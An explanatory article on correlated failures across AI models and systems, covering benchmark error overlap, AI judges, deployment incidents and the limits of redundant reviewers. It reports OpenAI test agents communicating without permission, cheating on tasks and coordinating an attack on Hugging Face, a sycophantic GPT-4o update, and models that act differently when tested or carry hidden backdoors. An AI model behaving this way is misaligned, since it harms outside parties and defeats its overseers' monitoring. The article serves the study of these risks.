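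Tempting wrong answers can't plausibly explain the agreement between every pair of models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22% of the HELM questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An operator who bought one to check the other would have had almost no protection, despite using two suppliers.

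### Why agreement is not the joint failure rate

The 60% figure is a share of the questions that both models missed, so it doesn't show how many questions that was. One pair of models might miss the same 10 of 1,000 questions and give the same wrong answer to six of them. Another pair might miss the same 200 and give the same wrong answer to 120. Agreement is 60% for each pair, but the less reliable pair misses questions together 20 times as often.

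The figure an operator needs depends on how the system uses the answers. If a second model takes over whenever the first is wrong, the system fails whenever both models are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. If the system compares the two answers and sends disagreements to a person, only identical wrong answers get through, at a rate of six per 1,000 in the first case and 120 per 1,000 in the second.

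Agreement between wrong answers also depends on the format of the test. When two models both get a yes/no question wrong, they always give the same answer, even if their failures are independent, because there is only one wrong answer.

### Which models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues estimated how much a shared company, a shared base architecture and accuracy each contribute to agreement on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On HELM, a shared company added 2.2 points. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, a shared company had no statistically significant effect.

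Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM than on the Hugging Face questions. For two models from different companies, the HELM estimates imply agreement of about 60% if both have average accuracy and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. The corresponding rise on the Hugging Face questions is only about five points. These results weaken the case for buying the best model from each of two suppliers to get independent errors.

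Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is the chance that both models are right, plus the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option. For two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.65. If the models agree on 85% of questions, CAPA is about 0.57. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as they would if their errors were independent, and 1 means they agree completely. When a model's probabilities for the options are available, CAPA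 uses those instead of only the top choice, so a narrow preference counts for less than a confident one.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its group that came from different developers. CAPA, their measure of how similar models' errors are, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary check suggested that using a different architecture may not be enough to reverse it.

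Joint failures can become rarer even as the correlation between models' failures rises, because better models also fail less often. Suppose two older models each fail 40% of questions and the correlation between their failures (φ) is 0.3, while two newer ones each fail 10% with a φ of 0.6. The older pair fails together on about 23% of questions and the newer pair on about 6%. If the failures were independent, these rates would be 16% and 1%, so assuming independence underestimates joint failures by a proportionally larger amount for the newer pair.

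### Shared errors in marking and hiring

Shared errors affect the scores when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge and treated its answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts any wrong answer that matches its own. The overrating was often greatest for models from the judge's own developer. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong.

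Goel and colleagues had nine AI models grade, without an answer key, free-text answers to 8,707 questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A test for joint failures graded by such a judge would therefore tend to undercount them.

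If employers' hiring models share errors, every employer may reject the same applicant. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same position. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, an applicant would have about a 0.3% chance of getting no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none. If all the employers used the same model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants and reject the other 75%. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom every employer should have rejected, so the figure doesn't measure how often the models failed together.

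Diversity also had a drawback in these simulations. In a version where each employer could hire only one person, employers hired the best-qualified applicants most reliably when they used the latest model from each developer. These models made more correlated errors than randomly chosen models did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

### Whether different writing means different errors

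In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou tested whether an operator could find less correlated models by comparing how they write. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 responses to each prompt from each model. They measured how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing two models' responses together instead of separately, since the saving is larger when texts share patterns. Some of the saving comes from using the same characters at similar rates, so the researchers repeated the measurement on scrambled responses and removed the part that the scrambled versions predicted.

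The same models then answered each question in ten benchmarks five times. For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou took the cases where at least one was wrong and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. Their chance baseline partly accounts for tempting wrong options, because it uses the wrong answers that the other 36 models gave.

Pairs of models whose writing differed more tended to share fewer errors. After adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on each of the ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four.

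This association is too weak to use for choosing a backup model. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank that remains after the adjustments. Chance-corrected shared error averaged 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike. Zero is the level expected if two models' errors were independent, so even the least similar pairs shared more errors than that on average. Some of the excess may arise because certain questions are hard for both models.

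The result also depends on the scrambling step. Without it, pairs of models whose writing differed more shared slightly more errors (a correlation of +0.101 after adjustment for accuracy). Similarity of meaning was no better a guide, since shared error was about 0.14 both for the pairs whose responses were closest in meaning and for those furthest apart. A company could use the compression measure to shortlist models, but it would still have to test them together.

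### The triage study and its joint error rate

Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a three-agent system whose agents erred together 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The figure comes from *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026). None of the agents was a language model. One was a random forest, in which 500 decision trees vote. Another looked up the five most similar past cases. The third combined the other two's ratings and decided which cases a person should see.

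The system rated 82,332 records of network traffic by how serious a threat each one posed. The two rating agents were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of records, so if their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8%. Both were actually wrong on 13.4%, about 3.5 times as many. At these error rates, the ratio could not have exceeded about 5.1. When the random forest made a mistake, the other agent was also wrong about 69% of the time. The agents worked in different ways, but they had learned from the same records and used the same 30 measurements of each one.

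Many systems ask a person to step in when their components disagree. In this system, 57% of all errors occurred when the two rating agents agreed, so checking for disagreement would have missed them. Among the dangerous errors, in which the system rated a threat too low, the share was 91%. That share is high partly because the system used the more severe rating when the agents disagreed, which prevented most of the dangerous errors that disagreement could have revealed.

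On a second task, predicting whether hospital patients would be readmitted, the ratio was only 1.30. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because the random forest was wrong on about half of the hospital cases, which meant the ratio there could not have exceeded two. But φ was also lower on the hospital task, at 0.28 compared with 0.61 on the first.

McDonnell and colleagues then replaced the agent that looked up past cases with a support vector machine, another standard type of classifier. On the network records, φ fell from 0.61 to 0.52 and the system made fewer dangerous errors. On the hospital records, φ rose from 0.28 to 0.70 and dangerous errors increased by 3.1 percentage points. The same replacement may therefore make models fail together less often on one task and more often on another.

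### Whether hard questions explain the shared errors

Jo and colleagues used largely the same leaderboard results as Kim and colleagues when they found that adjusting for difficulty removed much of the excess agreement. Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers. The adjustment uses item response theory, a set of statistical models for exam results. The simplest is the Rasch model, which *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes as separating a model's overall performance, θ, from a question's easiness, β:

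P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + β)).

A two-parameter version adds a number for how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. The analyst fits the formula to all the results, subtracts each predicted result from the actual one, and checks whether two models' remainders are correlated.

This remaining correlation can be zero even when joint failures are common. For example, suppose two models each fail 10% of 500 easy questions and 50% of 500 hard ones, and their failures are independent within each group. Each model fails 300 questions, so an analyst who ignored difficulty and assumed independence would expect 90 joint failures. There will actually be about 130, nearly all on hard questions. Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts this kind of excess. Adjusting for difficulty brings the correlation to zero, but the operator still has about 130 requests that neither model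 can handle.

The drop that Zinner reports, from 0.498 to −0.018, should be read the same way. The two figures are also different statistics. The first is a median CAPA and the second is a median correlation between remainders, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much of the agreement is due to difficulty.

Zinner's data covered 395 models and 27,842 questions, but only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to compare. Readers can't use the published files to recompute every result from the original answers. When Zinner also tested ten models on 1,500 new questions, a small positive dependence of 0.068 (interval 0.039 to 0.093) remained after the adjustment. In both sets of results, the groups of models that failed together were almost unrelated to the companies that made the models.

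An average near zero is also weaker evidence of independence than it seems. The usual way of fitting these formulas sets each question's difficulty so that the predicted number of failures equals the actual number. If 60 of 100 models miss a question, the predictions for that question add up to 60 failures, so when some models fail more than predicted, others must fail less. Negative correlations between groups of models then cancel positive ones within groups, and the average can be close to zero even if each group has a serious blind spot. Which pairs of models remain correlated is more informative than the average.

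As with OpenAI's models, Jo and colleagues could detect the similarity among 40 random forests only after adding other kinds of models to the analysis, including 25 simulated models whose errors were random. The forests were trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

Their analysis of the leaderboards also treats every answer option as a separate item. HELM's 14,042 questions become 56,168 items, and an item's "difficulty" includes how tempting a wrong option is. If every medical assistant had learned the same wrong dose from one web page, this method would record that dose as an unusually tempting wrong answer. Adjusting for difficulty would then remove the correlation that an investigator was looking for.

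Before this dispute began, Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain why similarity rises with accuracy. Difficulty could still account for much of the similarity at every level of accuracy, so their finding doesn't contradict Jo and colleagues'. For HELM, Jo and colleagues leave open whether the models are nearly independent once difficulty is taken into account, or so alike that the data can't reveal their dependence.

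*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* places every model and every question on a map. Other things being equal, a model is more likely to answer a question correctly the nearer the two are. An analyst could use the map to find questions that are unusually hard for one group of models, which a single difficulty score per question would hide. But if every model made the same mistake on a question, the analysis would still show only that the question was difficult.

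A correlation near zero after the adjustment is therefore some evidence against a hidden cause that affects only some of the models, but it is no evidence against one that affects them all.

### What high scores hide

As models approach a perfect score, there are fewer errors to compare. GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, has 198 items, so a model that scores 96% gets about eight wrong. If two such models failed independently, they would share 0.3 errors on average.

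If the two models share four of their eight errors, the best estimate is that the second model fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong, but the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 84%. If they share none, the second could still fail on up to 31% of the questions the first gets wrong, at 95% confidence, while independence predicts 4%. Tieman and Markou left out any pair with fewer than 30 questions on which at least one model made an error. Two models with eight errors each have at most 16 such questions if each answers once, so this rule would exclude them. A tester would need about 2,500 questions to collect 100 errors from a model that scores 96%.

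Mistakes in the answer key also matter more at high scores. If four of the 198 official answers are wrong and both models give the right ones, the benchmark records four joint failures with identical "wrong" answers. If each model also makes four other errors and none of them overlap, φ is about 0.48 even though the models never failed together. The benchmark can also miss a real joint failure, when both models make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key and it marks them correct.

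Faulty answer keys could also contribute to the finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. If 2% of the official answers are wrong and a model answers those questions correctly, those questions make up 5% of the recorded errors for a model that scores 60% and half of them for a model that scores 96%. Two accurate models would often give the same answer to these questions because both were right, yet both would be marked wrong. Neither Kim and colleagues' measure nor CAPA can separate such cases from real shared mistakes.

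Contamination, where test questions and their answers get into a model's training data, can hide joint failures. For example, two models that each fail 10% of new questions, independently, fail together on 1%. If both have memorised the same half of a benchmark, each fails only 5% of it and they fail together on 0.5%. That is half their joint failure rate on new questions, so they look safer to combine than they are. It is also twice the 0.25% that independence would predict, so their failures look correlated.

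Multiple-choice questions also differ from most real requests. Goel and colleagues point out that people mainly use these models for free-text answers, which are harder to score and compare. Two assistants can both give a patient dangerous advice in different words, or for different reasons, and a count of matching answers would miss that shared failure. Tieman and Markou tested models without tools, so their results don't show how often agents fail together when they search the web or change files.

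How often two models fail together also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose both fail together on 10% of a benchmark's exam-style questions and on 0.1% of routine requests. If 5% of a company's requests resemble the exam and the rest are routine, the models will fail together on about 0.6% of requests, far below the benchmark's 10%. But if another 5% of requests are of a type missing from the benchmark, and both models fail on the same half of those, the joint failure rate rises to about 3% with no change in either model's benchmark score.

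## Shared causes that arise in deployment

Benchmark studies compare fixed models that answer one question at a time. Once a model is deployed, its supplier updates it, and its copies share servers and support staff and sometimes exchange messages. Any of these can make many systems fail together, even if the model passed every test when tested alone. The incidents below are limited to those that companies chose to explain publicly, so they show how such failures happen but not how often.

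### Updates sent to every copy

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows and regularly receives files of new rules for spotting attacks. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a file that made computers crash. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices crashed, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were less than 1% of all Windows devices, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines.

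CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a defect that had been in Falcon since February. One type of rule could examine 21 pieces of information about a computer's activity, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm while every rule accepted anything in the 21st position, because Falcon then never read the missing value. One rule in the July file required a specific value there, so Falcon tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

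CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule by hand and with 12 automated cases. The rule type had also passed a stress test, and several earlier files had worked in service. But all 12 cases had a wildcard in the 21st position, so repeating them any number of times would not have revealed the defect. Another program checked the July rules before release, but it was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values.

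The crash was a common-cause failure, since no computer passed it to another. The disruption that followed at airlines and hospitals was a cascade.

Trying the July file on a single machine would almost certainly have caught the defect, because any computer with the file crashed the next time Windows reported a certain kind of routine activity. CrowdStrike had tested the rule type when it created it, but did not run each later set of rules inside Falcon before release, as it does now. An AI supplier takes the same risk if it tests a model thoroughly and then changes the model's standing instructions without repeating the tests.

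In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI had tested the update, but the tests did not measure sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

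The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users liked the model. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

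A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because the test measured users' approval and a sycophantic model is good at winning approval. Users' ratings also influenced both the training and the test, so a model that learned to please raters would tend to score well on the test meant to check it.

This too was a common-cause failure, because one set of changes altered the model's behaviour for everyone who used it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, but the company has not said how many received harmful answers. OpenAI could have tested for the problem in advance, since its guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy and its staff had discussed the risk. It has since added such a test, though it concedes that its evaluations won't catch everything.

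### Shared servers and chips

A model's answers also depend on the software and hardware that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on each.

The first fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers then raised the share, to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

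The failures were also concentrated on certain users, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted independently, two in a row would be misrouted about once in 15,600 attempts, compared with once in 125 if the second always followed the first. Asking again to check a doubtful answer therefore protected users less than it would have if each request had been routed independently.

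The second fault was a wrong setting on the servers that used Google's chips. It occasionally made Claude produce characters or words that made no sense in context, such as Thai script in the middle of an English answer. The setting affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. A company that had Sonnet 4 check the work of Opus 4 could have found both unreliable in the same week for a reason unrelated to either model's training.

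The third was a defect in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the defect without Anthropic's knowledge. The company removed the workaround in late August 2025 because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. A fast method for finding the most probable next words then sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. The fault could also appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

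Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups missed the problems users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that the company had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation and obscured their shared causes, as scattered failures did in the fleet with the rare trigger phrase.

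A benchmark could miss the first fault when it affected few requests. Suppose a model normally passes 80% of a 1,000-question test, and 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server and fail. The expected score drops by 0.64 percentage points, but chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. A tester would need roughly 30,000 questions to have a good chance of detecting that drop. At the 16% peak, the expected drop would be nearly 13 points and easy to see. But if the tester ran the benchmark on correctly configured servers, the fault would not lower the score at all.

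All three faults were common-cause failures, but they spread unevenly. The two that involved Google's chips did not affect customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. The third, misrouting, did affect those customers, but it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Running the same model on separate infrastructure therefore limited the effect of serving faults, though it would not protect against an error in the model's weights.

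Better testing could have caught the first two faults. Anthropic has added a check for unexpected characters, and says it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. The compiler defect was harder to test for, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A test had to reproduce the server conditions as well as the prompt.

Processors can also return wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) reports a few faulty processor cores in every several thousand machines at Google. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit et al., 2021) describes a core at Facebook that returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53. Such a fault usually affects one core, so running a second copy of the model on another machine gives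 good protection. The protection is weaker if a whole batch of chips has the same weakness, or if the error occurs during training and alters the weights that every copy receives. A benchmark run on a healthy chip can't reveal a faulty one elsewhere. Operators can look for faulty cores by giving each one calculations with known answers, but some fail only at certain temperatures or on certain data.

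### Too many requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point and that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some waited too long for a reply and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and instructed its cars to pull over and park. It has not published how many cars got stuck.

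The company had good reason to trust each part of this arrangement. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver, and the confirmation procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. Even on the day of this power cut, the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, each of which would have counted as a pass in a test that scored crossings separately.

Those results are weak evidence about a larger power cut because delays can grow abruptly once requests exceed capacity. Suppose a support team can answer 20 requests a minute. If the cars send 15 a minute, the team keeps up and a car seldom waits long. If they send 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, so after an hour 600 cars are waiting and the next one will wait half an hour. Tests with one car, or with a fleet that sends 15 requests a minute, would show only fast replies.

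The incident began as a common-cause failure, since one power cut led many cars to call on the same limited service. It then became partly a cascade because, as Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out, some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car as independent.

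Waymo could have found this weakness without a blackout by simulating thousands of requests and measuring how long the replies took. Such a test would examine the support service, not the driving software, so road testing could not replace it. The test would also have to assume a large enough power cut, and experience with smaller ones may have made that seem unnecessary.

Asking for help is a cautious choice for one car but a poor one when hundreds do it at once. Waymo has started giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively, which should make them rely less on the support service. But Waymo is sending the change to the whole fleet, so any mistake would reach every car.

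Customers of an AI supplier can also create a shared cause of failure. If several companies use the same main model and the same backup, a failure of the main model sends all their requests to the backup at once. Each company may have tested the switch successfully on its own, but those tests would not show whether the backup could handle everyone's traffic together.

### Agents that influence each other

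In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but many found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. Hundreds then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the company whose leaderboard appears in the benchmark studies.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate how its agents had behaved. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, over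 90% quickly took part.

The agents' shared training helps explain why so many behaved alike. They were copies of a few models, and one internal research model accounted for most of the activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four tendencies that contributed: cheating on tasks, persisting when a task seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. Unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI believes this tendency came from training that allowed models to work in teams.

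The agents also shared an obstacle. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The behaviour then spread through messages. One agent acted as coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of the work assignments on the board. Agents that received its assignments often passed work on to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the coordinator. OpenAI describes another agent that recognised an action as unauthorised and paused. A different agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

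The incident was therefore both common-cause and cascading, but the numbers don't show how much each effect contributed. About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack, compared with at most a few per cent of all agents launched. But the agents that found the board usually had impossible tasks, so they might have behaved differently from the rest even if nobody had written to them.

Testing one agent at a time can measure how often an agent starts such behaviour, but not how far the behaviour spreads. In a simple model, each agent that joins brings in R others on average. If R is below 1, one agent's action leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) participants in total, which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the behaviour can spread to most of the group.

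R can depend on the size of the group. Suppose each agent that joins an incident has a one-in-1,000 chance of persuading each other agent on the board to join. In a trial with 100 agents, R is about 0.1, and almost every incident stops with the agent that started it. With 2,000 agents, R is about 2, and many incidents will grow to include most of the group. A safe result with 100 agents therefore doesn't carry over to 2,000, even though the agents are identical.

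The messages also broke the 3/n rule's assumption that the benchmark's tests are independent. Some agents took risks to gather information for the others, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks.

OpenAI had some warning, because one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May. But the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They had the shared service rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and agents set up a new one on 8 July. The company later searched its training records with an automated monitor, which it had improved using hindsight, and found that the rate of unauthorised communication had been rising. A test that ran many agents and looked for contact between them might have caught the problem earlier.

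The outside investigators had six days on site, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. Their analysis covers only agents that used the board, so it can't show how other agents would have responded to the same messages.

### Many customers, few suppliers

How far a shared failure spreads also depends on how many organisations use the same supplier. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and found that outside suppliers provided about a third of the firms' AI applications. The three most common cloud providers accounted for 73% of those that firms named. The equivalent figure was 44% for model providers and 33% for data providers.

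These shares put a lower limit on how often firms depend on the same company. If the three leading cloud suppliers split the 73% equally, two mentions picked at random would be of the same one of the three about 18% of the time. Unequal shares would raise that figure, possibly to more than 50%. For models, the lower limit is about 6%.

The true overlap may be larger, because a firm may not know which companies its suppliers depend on. Claude is available from Anthropic, Amazon and Google, so a bank could list three suppliers while using only one model. The misrouting fault affected customers of all three, though at very different rates.

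Market share is also a poor guide to the damage a shared failure can do. The CrowdStrike failure hit less than 1% of Windows devices but still disrupted airlines and hospitals, because of what those devices were used for. Nor does having two suppliers guarantee a firm a usable backup. *The self-inflicted wounds of tech monoculture*, a FedScoop opinion article by the procurement specialist Michael Garland, cites a study by the consultancy Bain in which 71% of companies used a single cloud provider and the rest spent an average of 95% of their cloud budget on one. A second provider that receives so little of the budget may not be ready to take over the remaining work.

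Insurers have begun to worry about such links because one cause could produce claims from many customers at once. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) describes a report, published in November 2026 by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, that distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration means that organisations depend on the same supplier, model or infrastructure, so one breakdown affects them all. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or decision rules, even without a common supplier.

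Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* describes a study by the insurer Zurich, which argues that using several suppliers can give companies a false sense of security. The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 with Zurich's own executives and 14 with outside experts. The interviews show what people in the industry fear, but they don't measure how often different systems fail together. The studies of shared benchmark errors are better evidence on that point.

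The two kinds of risk call for different investigations. An insurer or regulator has to ask suppliers whether they share infrastructure, such as a rented data centre. Joint tests can reveal correlation between different models. Without these tests, the correlation may emerge only slowly, through similar complaints, lawsuits and insurance claims against seemingly unrelated companies.

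## Failures that leave the test record unchanged

A fault in a server or an update can escape testing because nobody tried the right input or measured the right thing. Other defects escape because a system that has them would pass the test exactly as a sound system would. The argument that testing can't rule out such defects has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a defective system and a sound one would produce the same test record, the record can't show which of them the tester has.
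2. Some defects that AI systems share meet this condition.
3. Passing the test therefore doesn't rule out those defects.

The first premise follows from the rules of probability. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain defect. If a defective model would pass the test half the time and a sound one would always pass, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. If a defective model would always pass too, the chance stays at 10% however often the assessor repeats the test. A pass doesn't raise the chance either, so the argument gives no reason to think the defect is likely.

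Whether the second premise holds depends on the test as well as the defect. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) separates failures that no available measurement could reveal from those that a known check would have caught if someone had run it. CrowdStrike's faulty file is of the second kind. Bajaj's example of the first kind is a bug in a widely used library for training language models. One line used an average over a whole response where it needed a separate value for each token. Training seemed to go well because the usual measure of error kept falling, and a contributor found the bug only by comparing the code with another developer's specification. Different companies' models could have picked up the same defect from this code. But a programmer could also have found the bug by checking the line against a hand calculation, so a defect that one kind of test misses may be easy to find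 with another.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a general version of the argument in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. The proof assumes that testers see a finite set of interactions, that a model's behaviour can depend on clues about whether it is in a test, and that two models exist which behave identically in the tests and differently elsewhere. A tester who sees only behaviour in those tests then cannot tell the two models apart. The result depends mainly on the assumption that such a pair exists, and the proof does not show how common such pairs are.

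A model can behave differently outside the tests without recognising a test. In Santos-Grueiro's example, a simulated agent has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but half the layouts in real use have none. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. Another has learned to follow the guardrails and fails without them. A third takes the safe route when it detects guardrails, but otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. All three would pass every test. If a company deployed 10,000 copies of either flawed agent, all of them would be in danger at the same bridges.

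Cryptographers have also proved that, under standard assumptions, a developer can hide a backdoor (a secret trigger for chosen behaviour) that no tester with realistic computing power could find by querying the model.

### When the test has the same fault

Suppose an online shop must not charge a customer twice for a repeated payment request. Each request carries a key that identifies repeats, and the specification ties that key to the customer. An AI coding agent writes the program and its tests, but mistakenly ties the key to the login session. If a customer logs out and back in before retrying, the program charges her again, and the tests count the second charge as correct. Every test passes, just as it would if the program and the tests were both right.

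Sion and April warn about this kind of failure in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), although their experiment did not produce one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services, including one for booking rooms, and tests for them. It did this five times, and all 15 programs passed the researchers' hidden tests.

The model's own tests were less complete. Sion and April planted 46 faults, one at a time, in reference versions of the services. The builder's tests caught 85.1% of them on average, while tests that the same model wrote in a new conversation caught 95.4%. Two of the faults tied data to the login session instead of the user. The builder's programs handled this correctly, but its tests missed these faults in all ten trials. The tests from the new conversation caught them in six.

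Using another developer's model to write the tests did not help, as GPT-5.5's tests also caught 85.1% of the faults. The study compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task. The builder also made no misreading that its own tests could share, so the experiment couldn't show whether a different model would be better at catching one. The published results imply that one planted fault escaped every set of tests, including GPT-5.5's, in every run.

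Having the verifier read the specification before it sees any code may prevent some shared misreadings. When the same-model verifier did this, it usually raised at least two of the five points that the researchers had deliberately left unclear. A person could then settle what the specification meant before the same misreading ended up in both the program and its tests.

The software that runs the tests can also be a shared cause. Sion and April's software couldn't run tests written in one common format and recorded them as failures. Of the 323 verifier tests that first looked invalid, 282 had only this problem. The researchers discovered it after the builder model rejected the resulting complaints. These false alarms gave someone a reason to investigate, which nobody would have had if the software had recorded the tests as passes.

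An AI grader can hide failures in the same way. Kim et al. and Goel et al. found that AI graders tend to overrate models whose mistakes resemble their own.

### Why adding reviewers may not help

A company might respond by adding more AI reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use the beta-factor model from safety engineering to work out how much this would help. Let γ be the probability that a shared cause makes every reviewer miss a fault, and let q be the probability that a reviewer misses it otherwise. The probability that all k reviewers miss it is

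P(all miss) = γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

Adding reviewers shrinks qᵏ towards zero but leaves γ unchanged, so the share of missed faults can't fall below γ.

For example, suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults, and 90% of those misses come from a cause that all the reviewers share. Then γ is 9%. Two reviewers would both miss about 9.01% of faults, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. A hundred reviewers would still all miss the same 9%.

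Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the 90% figure for reviewers from the same model family without measuring it. For reviewers from different suppliers, they relied on an earlier finding that nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. This implies a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' misses. But that study was about judges of generated text, and the misses of reviewers who look for faults may be more or less correlated.

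Even a correct correlation doesn't determine the floor. The table shows two models in which each reviewer misses 10% of faults and every pair of reviewers has the same correlation. In one, a shared blind spot makes all the reviewers miss certain faults. In the other, faults vary continuously in difficulty, as inputs do in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

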